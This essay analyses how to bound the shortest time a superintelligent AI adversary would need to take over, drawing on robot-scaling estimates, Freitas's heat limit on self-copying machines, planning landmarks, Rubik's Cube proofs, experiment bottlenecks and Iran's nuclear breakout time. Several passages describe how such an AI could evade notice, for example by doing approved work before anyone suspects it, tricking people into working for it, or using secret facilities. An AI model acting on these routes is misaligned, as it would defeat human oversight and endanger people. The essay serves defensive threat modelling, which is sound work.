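Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that fruit flies prove physical things can double very quickly, but it calls the comparison weak evidence on its own, since anybody can answer with a slower animal. It would rather see people design a specific technology, state how many AI workers there are and how good they are, and estimate how long the work would take. The only public example it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. If the design works, it gives a much better upper bound on the shortest doubling time for solar power than the flies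 do.

Physics calculations can also rule out a method, but people easily rule out too much. According to Epoch AI, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903, 41 years before a rocket got to space, that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that solid fuels like gunpowder could not. He was right about gunpowder, but in 1961 NASA's Scout rocket, which burned solid fuel in all four stages, put a satellite into orbit. The limit came from the solid fuels available in 1903, and chemists later made better ones.

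### Wartime factories or the laws of physics

The LessWrong discussion *How quickly could robots scale up* shows how much an estimate depends on its starting point. The original post suggests that converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year in under five years. One commenter compared this with the Second World War, when, on a quick look at the data, combat aircraft output seemed to have risen about tenfold in a year or two and then doubled each year. The commenter guessed that a similar effort today could raise output from 10,000 humanoid robots a year to a billion in five years, and that superintelligent managers could do it in about one. The post's author replied that the five-year guess requires tenfold growth every year, which is more than the wartime factories achieved, but thought it plausible that superintelligence could speed things up a further fivefold. The author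 also passed on a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production.

Another participant thought there should be a range of estimates, and a reply offered one. Its lower bound was the speed of past human efforts, increased about fivefold to allow for superintelligence. The other end was Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, "or something similarly fast that we haven't thought of yet", with physics or biology as the comparison.

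The wartime record gives a lower bound on speed, and so the longest time a superintelligence should need. Physics gives an upper bound on speed, and so the shortest time. Both bounds run in the right direction, but neither is firm. The factor of five is a guess, and the wartime managers had a government that could order car companies to stop making cars. The shortest time depends on a scenario whose feasibility people dispute and on any methods nobody has thought of, and the thread derives no minimum time from either.

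Industrial records are still the better guide to what companies will probably do. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates plausible production rates from comparable products, factory construction times, and the supply of components. Those estimates would suit an investor or regulator planning for the next few years. But an adversary doesn't have to build the kind or size of machine that customers want. Another participant in the LessWrong thread assumed that a machine a quarter of the size works four times as fast, and calculated that small self-copying robots could double every five weeks. That is about a tenth of Forethought's one-year doubling time, and most of the difference comes from choosing a different machine.

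Epoch AI gives a sensible account of what such estimates can establish. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build some technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, even if we have no idea how. If the expert-level systems couldn't, Epoch AI claims only that this would help people find out where they disagree. It rightly doesn't conclude that the smarter systems would fail too.

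### A limit set by heat

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, uses thermodynamics to estimate how long tiny machines would take to convert all living matter into copies of themselves. He assumes that the chemical work takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, which ends up as heat. If the machines work slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, roughly the warming he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately, the process takes about 20 months. Faster machines release the same heat in less time, which makes them hotter and easier to detect.

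The trade-off follows from a short formula. If the machines convert a mass m at an energy cost of e per kilogram, and can release heat at a rate P without anyone noticing, the time they need is

t = m × e / P

An adversary that accepts twice the heat output finishes in half the time, or about ten months. One whose machines need 10 megajoules per kilogram instead of 100 finishes in two months without any extra warming.

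The 20-month figure comes only partly from natural law. Conservation of energy means the heat must go somewhere, but the 100-megajoule figure is for the designs Freitas considered foreseeable, and the 4°C figure depends on how closely people watch the climate. His list of limits on the machines' speed also includes how fast they can spread, the resistance of living things and, "most importantly", our readiness to stop them. The bound also applies only to an adversary that wants to convert the whole living world without being noticed, and a takeover would require far less than that.

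Critics attacked the assumption about energy almost at once. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (May 2000), Yudkowsky endorsed the computer scientist Hal Finney's complaint that Freitas had given the defenders extraordinarily sophisticated machines and the attackers machines less efficient than green plants. If Finney was right, the 20 months is too long. Even so, Freitas's paper is a better model for timing arguments than Sokolsky's table of inventions, because anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how the answer changes.

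### Becoming superhuman and taking over

Limits on thinking are harder to determine than limits on heat. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, examines how far and how quickly AI could surpass people. He takes seriously the argument that extra intelligence wouldn't help much because the world is too unpredictable, with small errors growing as forecasts extend further ahead. But people may be far from the limit. In a forecasting contest, the best volunteers in psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the project's other volunteers predicted events 100 days away.

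Sotala also reviews how people become experts. They need practice and quick, clear feedback, which weather forecasters get and intelligence analysts mostly don't. This suggests that waiting for feedback could slow down even a very fast learner. If a skill can come only from seeing how events turn out, and existing records don't cover enough events, the learner has to wait for new ones. But nobody knows which skills are like that for an AI system, or how much it could learn from existing records.

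Sotala concludes that we have no "nontrivial lower bounds" on how long an AI system might take to reach superhuman capability, and that it remains plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. The first claim means only that we can't rule out a very short time, so a reader who expects it to take 40 years can accept the claim without changing their mind.

T*, the shortest possible time for a takeover, is a different quantity, and an analyst may start timing it only once the system is already superhuman. A system that became superhuman over a weekend might still have to wait for builders, like the fast designer in the 100-day project. Another might take decades to surpass people at everything but need only a few of those abilities to take over.

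*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time from the first AGI to a system that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, 50% for less than ten and 75% for less than fifty. The definition of that later system assumes that somebody has already given it control of laboratories and factories. An adversary that nobody would willingly give them to would need additional time to get them.

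## When a physical floor applies to every plan

A physical floor puts a lower bound on T*, the shortest possible time, only if it applies to a necessary step, one that every plan for the goal must contain. For example, heat takes about 12 days to spread through a metre of concrete, and no adversary can speed that up, but an adversary that builds in steel avoids the delay. We can seldom show from physics alone that a step is necessary.

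### Three routes and a shared step

Suppose analysts know three routes to some goal. From the physical floors along each route, they work out that the routes would take anyone at least 12, 20 and 45 days. All three include a concrete block about 65 centimetres thick, which takes five days to cool.

An adversary that knows only these routes needs at least 12 days. An adversary that can look for others may find a fourth route that uses the same block and takes six days, so 12 days is not a lower bound on T*. It isn't an upper bound either, because a floor only rules out finishing sooner. The route with the 12-day floor might take 90 days or might not work at all.

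The five days are more promising, because they apply to any unlisted route that includes the block. If the analysts can show that every plan includes it, T* is at least five days. If they know only that their own three routes include it, T* could still be an hour.

| What the analysts have shown | Lower bound on T* |
|---|---|
| Nobody can beat 12, 20 and 45 days on the listed routes | none |
| Every plan includes the 5-day step | 5 days |
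| Every plan follows one of the three listed routes | 12 days |

To claim the 12 days, the analysts would need to prove that their list of routes is complete, and Yudkowsky argues that they can't.

If every plan needs two steps, one taking at least five days and the other at least three, the bound is eight days only if one step has to finish before the other can begin. If the adversary can do both at once, the bound is five days. If every plan needs just one of the two steps, and either will do, the bound is three days.

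Researchers who write planning software call necessary steps "landmarks". *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that works. In one example, a program has to stack toy blocks. If block C has to go on block A, and block D is on C, every plan must clear C first. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) gives matching definitions for actions and for sets of facts, at least one of which must come true.

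A program can use landmarks to put a lower bound on the cost of the best plan without finding one. According to *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (2016), Karpas and Domshlak showed how to divide the costs of actions among the landmarks a plan has yet to reach, so that the total never exceeds the cost of the best plan. Dividing the costs keeps the program from counting an action twice when it achieves two landmarks.

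To find landmarks, the program first makes the problem easier. The easier problem keeps all the old plans and adds new ones, so anything required by every plan for the easier problem is also required by every plan for the real one. Analysts could do the same with an adversary by granting it unlimited intelligence, money and luck, then asking what it would still have to do.

But planning software starts with a complete list of the possible actions, which an analyst timing a takeover doesn't have. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that even with that list, deciding whether a fact is a landmark is "PSPACE-complete", which puts it in a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case.

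### The fewest turns for Rubik's Cube

People who study Rubik's Cube have proved a lower bound on every possible solution to the hardest position without listing the solutions. God's Number is the number of turns that position needs if the solver always finds the shortest way. Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge finally worked it out, and their paper, *God's Number is 20*, reports that others had shown by 1980 that it was at least 18.

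The proof works by counting. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions. The first turn can be any of 18, since there are six faces and each can make a quarter turn either way or a half turn. Two turns lead to at most 243 further positions, not 18 × 18 = 324, because two turns of the same face are no better than one and the order doesn't matter for opposite faces. Continuing this way gives about 20 quintillion different sequences of up to 17 turns. Each sequence leads to just one position, so at least 23 quintillion positions take 18 or more turns to solve, however clever the solver is.

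The methods people knew were much slower. One of the early solution booklets probably needed about 80 turns in the worst case, and lowering the best guarantee from 52 turns to 20 took 29 years.

| Date | Turns known to be necessary for some position | Turns known to be enough for every position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 18 | 52 |
| May 1992 | 18 | 37 |
| January 1995 | 20 | 29 |
| August 2008 | 20 | 22 |
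| July 2010 | 20 | 20 |

Taking the best method known in 1981 as the minimum would have overestimated it by 32 turns. The counting argument gave a figure only two turns too low, and Michael Reid closed that gap in 1995 by proving that one position needs 20 turns.

Reid's lower bound also made the remaining work much easier. Since some position needs 20 turns, the researchers could stop work on each position once they had a solution of 20 or fewer. A good desktop computer could solve about 3,900 random positions a second this way, but needed nearly three seconds to find the shortest solution to one. The whole calculation would still have taken such a computer 35 years, so they spread it over a large number of Google's machines.

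The counting argument works because the rules list every move, every move counts as one, and everybody agrees on what a solved cube looks like. The proof applies to every sequence of turns, including those nobody has tried, but a child can still solve the cube without making 18 turns by pulling it apart and putting it back together.

The bound also applies only to the hardest positions. If somebody has turned a solved cube once, you can solve it in one turn. An analyst who doesn't know how close the adversary is to its goal can't use a bound worked out for the worst starting point.

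Nobody has a complete list of the moves available in the physical world, so to derive a bound on T* from a physical law, the analyst has to show that the goal itself requires the step the law limits. If you want someone on the Moon to answer a question they couldn't have seen coming, you have to wait at least 2.6 seconds, because a signal must go there and back. But few goals are that specific, and if you just want the right answer, you can ask someone on Earth.

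The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar distinction in *Technology Forecasting*. He thinks pessimistic forecasters tend to treat every step in a scheme as essential when "few steps are truly required". He makes exceptions for goals that the laws of physics rule out and for technologies with a real bottleneck. His example of a bottleneck comes from a proposal to produce a custom human genome by breeding embryos over many generations in the laboratory. The proposal depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and he suspects that only one procedure for this will work. But he expects people to get a custom genome sooner by building the DNA from scratch, which they could do in several ways. So even a real bottleneck in one technology may not delay someone who can reach the same goal another way.

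### Ways round a step

The concrete block in all three listed routes has a five-day floor set by natural law. But the builders use concrete because of current engineering practice, and a new design can shorten limits of that kind. An adversary could avoid the wait in at least four ways.

The adversary can use something other than concrete. A steel base might hold up the machine just as well, much as German aircraft replaced the missing artillery at the Meuse. Gwern gives the example of vacuum tubes, the glass switches in early computers. An engineer could have had excellent physical reasons for thinking that the tubes would soon stop shrinking, but would have been wrong to conclude that computers would too, because transistors replaced the tubes. To rule out substitutes, an analyst has to say what the step is for and show that nothing else could serve that purpose, which is much harder than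 showing that concrete cools slowly.

The adversary can also finish the step before the clock starts. If somebody poured the block last week, it has already cooled. Hoffmann and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a fact that is true at the start counts as a landmark even though nobody has to act to make it true. A step can therefore be necessary and add nothing to T*. An AI system may do months of approved work before anyone suspects it, and some of that work may also be useful for a takeover. Analysts who start timing at the first suspicious act will count steps that the system has already completed.

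The adversary can also use what other people have built, like the facility for sale in the 100-day project, where any concrete cooled years ago. Even if every plan needs a factory, some plans may not include building one. Claims about how long an adversary would need to build some piece of industry often leave out how much industry already exists.

Finally, the adversary may want something that doesn't require the step. Sokolsky didn't apply his 30-year figure to AI systems with no interest in surviving. Analysts usually have to guess what the adversary wants, so a step required for the goal they guessed may be irrelevant to its real one.

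A human competitor would think of most of these workarounds. A superintelligence would presumably find more, but an analyst who claims that a step is necessary should at least be able to rule out these four.

### Does an adversary have to run experiments?

Experiments are probably the best candidate for a necessary step. An adversary that needs something nobody has ever made may have to build trial versions and wait to see what they do.

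Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this with a simulated agent that improves its position by testing hypotheses one at a time. Intelligence in the model is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would turn out to be productive, the chance that it picks a productive one is

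π(β) = β + (1 − β) r

A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, and its speed-up over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances:

M = [ β_high + (1 − β_high) r ] / [ β_low + (1 − β_low) r ]

If half the hypotheses are productive, an "oracle" with β = 1 is less than twice as fast as a regular agent with β = 0.1, because the regular agent does pretty well by guessing. The oracle is about five times as fast if one in ten is productive, and about nine times as fast if one in a hundred is. As the productive fraction r approaches zero, the speed-up approaches β_high / β_low, which is ten here, but never exceeds it.

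This ceiling depends entirely on the values chosen for β. Luuk also simulates a nearly random agent with β = 0.0009, and the ceiling relative to that agent is more than a thousand. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so we can't use the formula to work out how much faster than people a superintelligence would be.

The simulations also give total times, with each test taking one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version.

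| Agent | β | Time with quick tests | Time with slow tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Oracle | 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

The oracle needs about nine tests in each version, so it takes 902 units in the physical version and 9.4 in the other. The delay accounts for nearly all the difference, though the physical version also has a more rugged landscape, meaning that the value of one hypothesis depends more on the others. Because the oracle chooses tests better, it finishes almost 8,000 units sooner than the regular agent, but it still has to wait for the tests it runs. That wait is about nine weeks if each test takes a week, or nine days if each takes a day.

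Luuk built the delay into the model, so the simulations can't show that it exists. He calls the fixed delay the model's "strongest structural commitment" and grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster, a possibility the model leaves out. He replies that somebody would first have to build and check the instruments. That's fair, but this is extra work at the start, and an adversary with a hundred tests to run may be willing to do it.

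The oracle also always picks the hypothesis with the largest immediate gain. An agent that looked further ahead might need fewer tests, so 902 is not a lower bound for every strategy, even in Luuk's simulated world. Luuk does argue that there is a minimum number of confirmations, n*, and that no agent can finish in less than n* times the length of a test. But this holds only because the agents in the model have to test hypotheses one by one. If an adversary could run nine tests in three batches of three, it would need 300 units instead of 900. Luuk answers that batches don't help when each test depends on the result of the last. He's right, so the minimum time depends on how many tests have to follow one another, as it does with Sokolsky's experiments.

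It's also odd that the oracle has to run tests at all, since it must already know how each test will come out to pick the best hypothesis every time. Luuk notes that this makes the oracle unrealistically generous to the other side, but he still adds 100 units for it to find out what it already knows. One could read those units as the time needed to build the thing, but then the delay comes from construction rather than from a need for evidence.

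Under the definition of T*, a plan counts if it would work, whether or not the adversary has any reason to trust it, so no test done purely to gain information is strictly necessary. An adversary that happens to guess the right design can build it untested, just as a thief who happens to dial the right combination first can open a safe without trying any others. To make experiments necessary, defenders have to ask instead how soon an adversary could be, say, 90% sure of success. That question is sensible and probably more useful, but its answer isn't a bound on T*.

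Luuk says his argument doesn't apply when existing knowledge is enough for the adversary's purpose, because the adversary then has nothing left to discover. He also accepts that tests can be very quick when the whole job happens on computers.

### Thinking in place of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that even extremely intelligent minds would sometimes have to wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on their book's website, they compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

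They think the comparison makes the delay look worse than it is, because a shopper can't get groceries by thinking, while a scientist can sometimes think instead of testing. Old observations may already contain the answer. A careful thinker may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards. It may build equipment that runs experiments faster. It can also take its ten best guesses, design something that works whichever of them is true, and skip the test.

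They also suggest running many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each test is right 70% of the time, the majority answer from 25 run side by side will be right about 98% of the time, with no extra waiting. This works only if the tests' errors are independent, because a flaw they all share would make them all wrong in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the photographs, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. They put the wait at eight years, which is right only if you count from 1911, when Einstein first suggested looking for the effect during an eclipse.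 He didn't complete general relativity until November 1915.

In 1911 Einstein predicted only half the correct amount by which the sun bends starlight. He found his mistake by working out the rest of the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. Thinking did replace a test in this case, but anything built using the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two. Einstein could also check his theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had observed it for many decades. An adversary can skip an experiment this way only if someone has already made the right observations, because thinking can't produce them.

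Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists predicted in 1964 and experimenters detected in 2012. He says the prediction became knowledge only with that detection. He may be right, but physicists had already relied on the theory for decades. An adversary only needs its machine to work and doesn't have to convince the rest of the field first.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after its researchers kept improving their methods. Two years out of 15 isn't much, but they mapped most of the genome in the last two years. If the researchers had had those methods from the beginning, the project would presumably have been much shorter, although they needed the earlier years to develop them.

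Space probes may be the best evidence that how much engineers test depends on how much they lose when an attempt fails. Software engineers try things constantly because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Engineers who build probes can't do that, so they think much harder before launch. They also test a great deal on the ground, and some probes still fail. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that the need for experiments is a weaker constraint than people expect, though they don't claim that it disappears.

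### Calculations that take too long

Some calculations would take longer than the experiments they are meant to replace, so the claim that experiments are necessary could still hold. If no computer can work out what a new material will do, the adversary has to make some and test it.

Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, for example, but they can't solve it exactly for anything complicated. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons. If you divide space into just ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible places, and an exact description needs 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever write that description down.

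Physicists use approximations instead, but these can still be slow. If the running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons takes nearly two years for 1,000. The result may also be off by 10%, even for a simple crystal.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, has used this kind of difficulty to argue against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, has argued that hard mathematics will always leave work for people. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results about hard problems usually concern methods that must give the exact best answer in every case, including the worst, and that an agent in the real world seldom needs that.

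The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the number of cities grows. But people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, a gap too small to matter to a salesman. An agent can also change the problem to an easier one. For example, a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor to guide robots that have trouble navigating by sight.

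Naam used protein folding as an example of how hard chemistry is for computers. A few years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of most natural proteins well without simulating how they fold. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. Those earlier experiments let it make a huge number of new ones unnecessary, but it might not do as well on a protein unlike anything in nature.

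Most of these famous problems are called "hard" because nobody has found a fast method for solving them, though nobody has proved that none exists. Computer scientists have strong reasons to believe none does, since a fast exact method for the travelling salesman problem would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems where people have also failed to find one. But this evidence still comes from a long search through plans people have conceived. It is much stronger than the evidence from Sokolsky's six inventions, but unlike the Rubik's Cube result, it doesn't account for every possibility.

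Sorting is an exception because we have a proof. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. Each comparison of two cards has two possible results, so 225 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²²⁵ orders, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Any method that works only by comparing cards will therefore sometimes need at least 226 comparisons. Gwern mentions sorting because you can avoid this limit. If you know what the cards are, you can mark 52 places on a table and put each card straight into its own, without comparing any two.

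Gwern's reply is convincing against the claim that hard problems make all AI systems weak, but it doesn't show that any particular calculation is feasible. He also says that anyone who wants to limit an AI system in this way needs a much more detailed analysis. For the new material, a defender would have to show that no one can calculate its behaviour accurately enough for the plan, that existing measurements don't contain the answer, and that the adversary couldn't choose a material that is easier to predict.

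## Timing claims that state their conditions

An analyst who can't show that every takeover plan needs new factories or experiments can still work out how long they would take an adversary that does need them. The result is a conditional timing claim, a lower bound that names what it depends on:

Any plan that must do X, with resources R, starting from state S, takes at least t.

In the 100-day project, an analyst could say that any plan that includes constructing the building takes at least 40 days with today's builders and the materials already on site. Buying an existing facility doesn't contradict this claim, because it involves no construction.

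| Part of the claim | How it answers the objection | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Step X | covers every plan that includes the step, even plans nobody has thought of | a plan that reaches the goal without the step |
| Resources R | a cleverer adversary still has to work with the machines it has | hidden machines, or better ones |
| Starting state S | fixes how much of the work is already done | signs that the adversary has done more of it |
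| Time t | comes from a law or a measured rate, not from a list of plans | somebody doing X faster with R, starting from S |

Only the last discovery would make the claim false. The others would show only that it doesn't cover this adversary. Sokolsky gives a figure of 30 years without specifying resources or a starting point, so it is hard to say what evidence, short of a takeover, would show that the figure was wrong.

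### Enriching uranium for one bomb

Nuclear breakout time is probably the best-known claim of this kind. It is the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. To raise the share of uranium-235, engineers spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. Each centrifuge separates the two only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

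Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in units of separative work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant to a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further. A plant can likewise enrich a lot of uranium slightly, for a reactor, or a little uranium greatly, for a bomb.

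The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, explains that the separative work per kilogram depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. It doesn't depend on the technology. If F kilograms of starting material yield P kilograms of product and leave T kilograms of waste, the standard formula for the work is

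W = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

where each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln( x / (1 − x) ). With N centrifuges that each do c units of work a year, the time in years is

t = W / (N × c)

The next table uses Holdren's figures for making 93% uranium with 0.3% left in the waste. The times assume that a weapon needs 25 kilograms and that the country has 5,060 centrifuges, each doing one unit a year.

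| Starting material | Work per kilogram | Work for 25 kg | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 202 | 5,050 | 12 months |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 58 | 1,450 | 3.4 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (60%) | 5.3 | about 130 | about 10 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning, when the machines have to process the most material. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium, but less than 20 kilograms of reactor fuel. By the time the uranium reaches 5%, the plant has done 71% of the work needed to reach 93%.

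Even a brilliant operator is bound by the formula, but can choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the waste. Leaving more saves work but uses more natural uranium. At 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the work per kilogram falls from 202 units to 178, while the natural uranium needed rises from 232 kilograms to 309. Even with unlimited natural uranium, the work never falls below about 137 units, so the 12 months could fall to about eight but no further. That bound covers every way of running those machines, including ways no human operator has considered, as long as c is the most a machine can do rather than what it usually does.

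### From one year to less than a week

In 2015 Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges and a large stock of slightly enriched uranium. The Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Under its agreement that year with the United States and other powers, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge for ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. It also had to keep its stock of uranium gas below 300 kilograms and enriched to no more than 3.67%. The US government calculated that these limits would raise the breakout time to at least a year.

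Outsiders could check that calculation because its conditions were public. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency, checked it shortly before the agreement in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He estimated that the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran was then running would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium, or three months using the existing enriched stock. Press reports said the agreement would allow about 6,500 centrifuges. By his calculation, these would need about nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight if Iran kept even 500 kilograms of its enriched stock. Both figures were below the year American officials were promising, so he asked what numbers they had used. The final agreement allowed fewer centrifuges and a smaller stock than he had assumed.

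The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) estimated the breakout time in February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports later official estimates. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week".

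These figures are consistent with the one-year claim, which was about 5,060 old machines and 300 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium. By 2025 Iran had newer machines and more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%. State Department officials also said that even if Iran returned to the old limits, its breakout time would stay below a year, because it had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. That knowledge let Iran use better machines to do the same amount of separative work.

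Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service called the status of Iran's nuclear programme unclear, and the next month the IAEA still couldn't verify where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency also didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

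The formula still holds, but outsiders no longer know what numbers to put into it. According to Iran Watch, once Iran had set up sites and centrifuges, it could theoretically make fuel for a small arsenal in less than a month if most of the material and some centrifuges were recoverable. If little or none of either was recoverable, it could take several years.

### Secret plants and unfinished bombs

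The one-year figure was based on the assumption that Iran would use the plants it had declared. The Arms Control Association and the Congressional Research Service both point out that the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Heinonen called this a "sneak-out", and noted that the Soviet centrifuge programme had run undetected for years and that a Syrian reactor had come as a surprise. The same formula applies to a secret plant, but nobody can calculate the plant's breakout time without knowing how many machines it has. A secret plant could be quite small if it started with uranium that a declared plant had already partly enriched. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is secretly producing weapons material.

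Iran might not need weapons-grade (90%) uranium to build a bomb. According to Holdren, 60% is enough for a powerful nuclear explosive, although the weapon would be weaker or heavier than one made with 90% uranium. An estimate of the time needed to reach 90% may therefore be correct without bounding the time needed to build a weapon, because a country in a hurry could skip that step.

A country with enough uranium still has to make the weapon. Estimates of how long Iran would need to do this vary far more than estimates of separative work. In 2022 a State Department official put it at about a year. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress it would take "several months". Holdren gives a range from a month to a year. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* reports a range of opinions, with some estimating two years and others believing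 that most of the work is already done.

The State Department official explained that the one-year estimate took account of gaps in Iran's knowledge and reflected its "fastest reasonable path to overcome them". That path is a plan people have conceived, and a cleverer adversary might find a faster one, so this part of the estimate is open to Yudkowsky's objection, unlike the separative work.

### From a million robots to a billion

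Suppose an AI system controls a million robots and needs a billion before it can run the economy without people. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each doubling takes at least six months, the system needs at least five years. If a doubling can take as little as one month, the bound falls to ten months. The bound depends just as much on how many robots there are at the start.

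| Robots at the start | Doublings to reach a billion | At six months each | At one month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 5 years | 10 months |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 100 million | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 months |

To get a lower bound, the analyst has to use the shortest doubling time the system could reach along the way, not the one it starts with. In Forethought's fastest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first took six months, ten doublings would take just under a year.

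The robot example is weaker than nuclear breakout because no formula fixes the doubling time. Published estimates range from about a year to a few days, and a clever adversary could shorten the doubling time by designing a better factory or a smaller robot. If an analyst makes the current production rate a condition of the claim, the bound is sound for adversaries that can't improve on that rate, but people expect a superintelligence to improve on it.

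The claim also applies only to plans that need a billion robots. An AI system that pays or tricks people into working for it may not need to build any robots until much later. A system that needs only ten million robots requires just over three doublings instead of ten, which takes about 20 months at six months per doubling.

### Upper limits and delays

Sometimes an analyst can show only that an adversary could do something within a certain time, as with the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 estimate of "less than one week." The earlier one-year figure gave negotiators a minimum time for Iran to finish by the declared route, but the 2025 figure gave them only a maximum.

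*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* shows how easily readers can mistake one kind of claim for the other. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The paper assumes that the AI systems of about 2030 will learn new skills slowly and be no quicker than people at making the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence. They would still make robots useful, and robots would eventually build more robots. If the robot industry doubled every year, ten years of growth would let it build about a thousand times as much computing hardware. Even AI systems that learn slowly could then do centuries of research in months, so the breakthroughs should come by 2050 at the latest.

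One reader objected that superintelligence seemed much closer than that. The author replied that the post gave only an upper bound, that a takeoff "might still happen at any moment", and that the chance of one by 2032 was 50%. The robot example also uses ten doublings, but it gives a lower bound. If each doubling takes at least a year, a plan that needs all ten can't finish within ten years. For the post's upper bound, each doubling takes at most a year, so the thousandfold growth will be complete by then, but an adversary that doesn't need that growth may act long before.

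The comparative claim that lengthening a step delays every plan that uses it is slightly too strong, because a step off the critical path may have time to spare. Adding 30 days to the building work in the 100-day project would stretch the construction plan to 130 days, but the purchase would still take 55. In general, if defenders add 30 days to a step that no plan uses more than once, T* rises by between zero and 30 days, but this doesn't establish a minimum time for a takeover.

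When negotiations on the Iran nuclear agreement ended, US intelligence thought that Iran would need a year to make a weapon, not counting the time to produce the uranium (the breakout time), and that it could do both at once. On that estimate, a finished bomb would have taken about a year whether the breakout time was three months or 12. The longer breakout time would have delayed a bomb only if Iran had already secretly finished the other work, in which case it could have added about nine months. The Arms Control Association thinks that work would be easier to hide than enrichment, so the negotiators had good reason to slow down the step they could watch.

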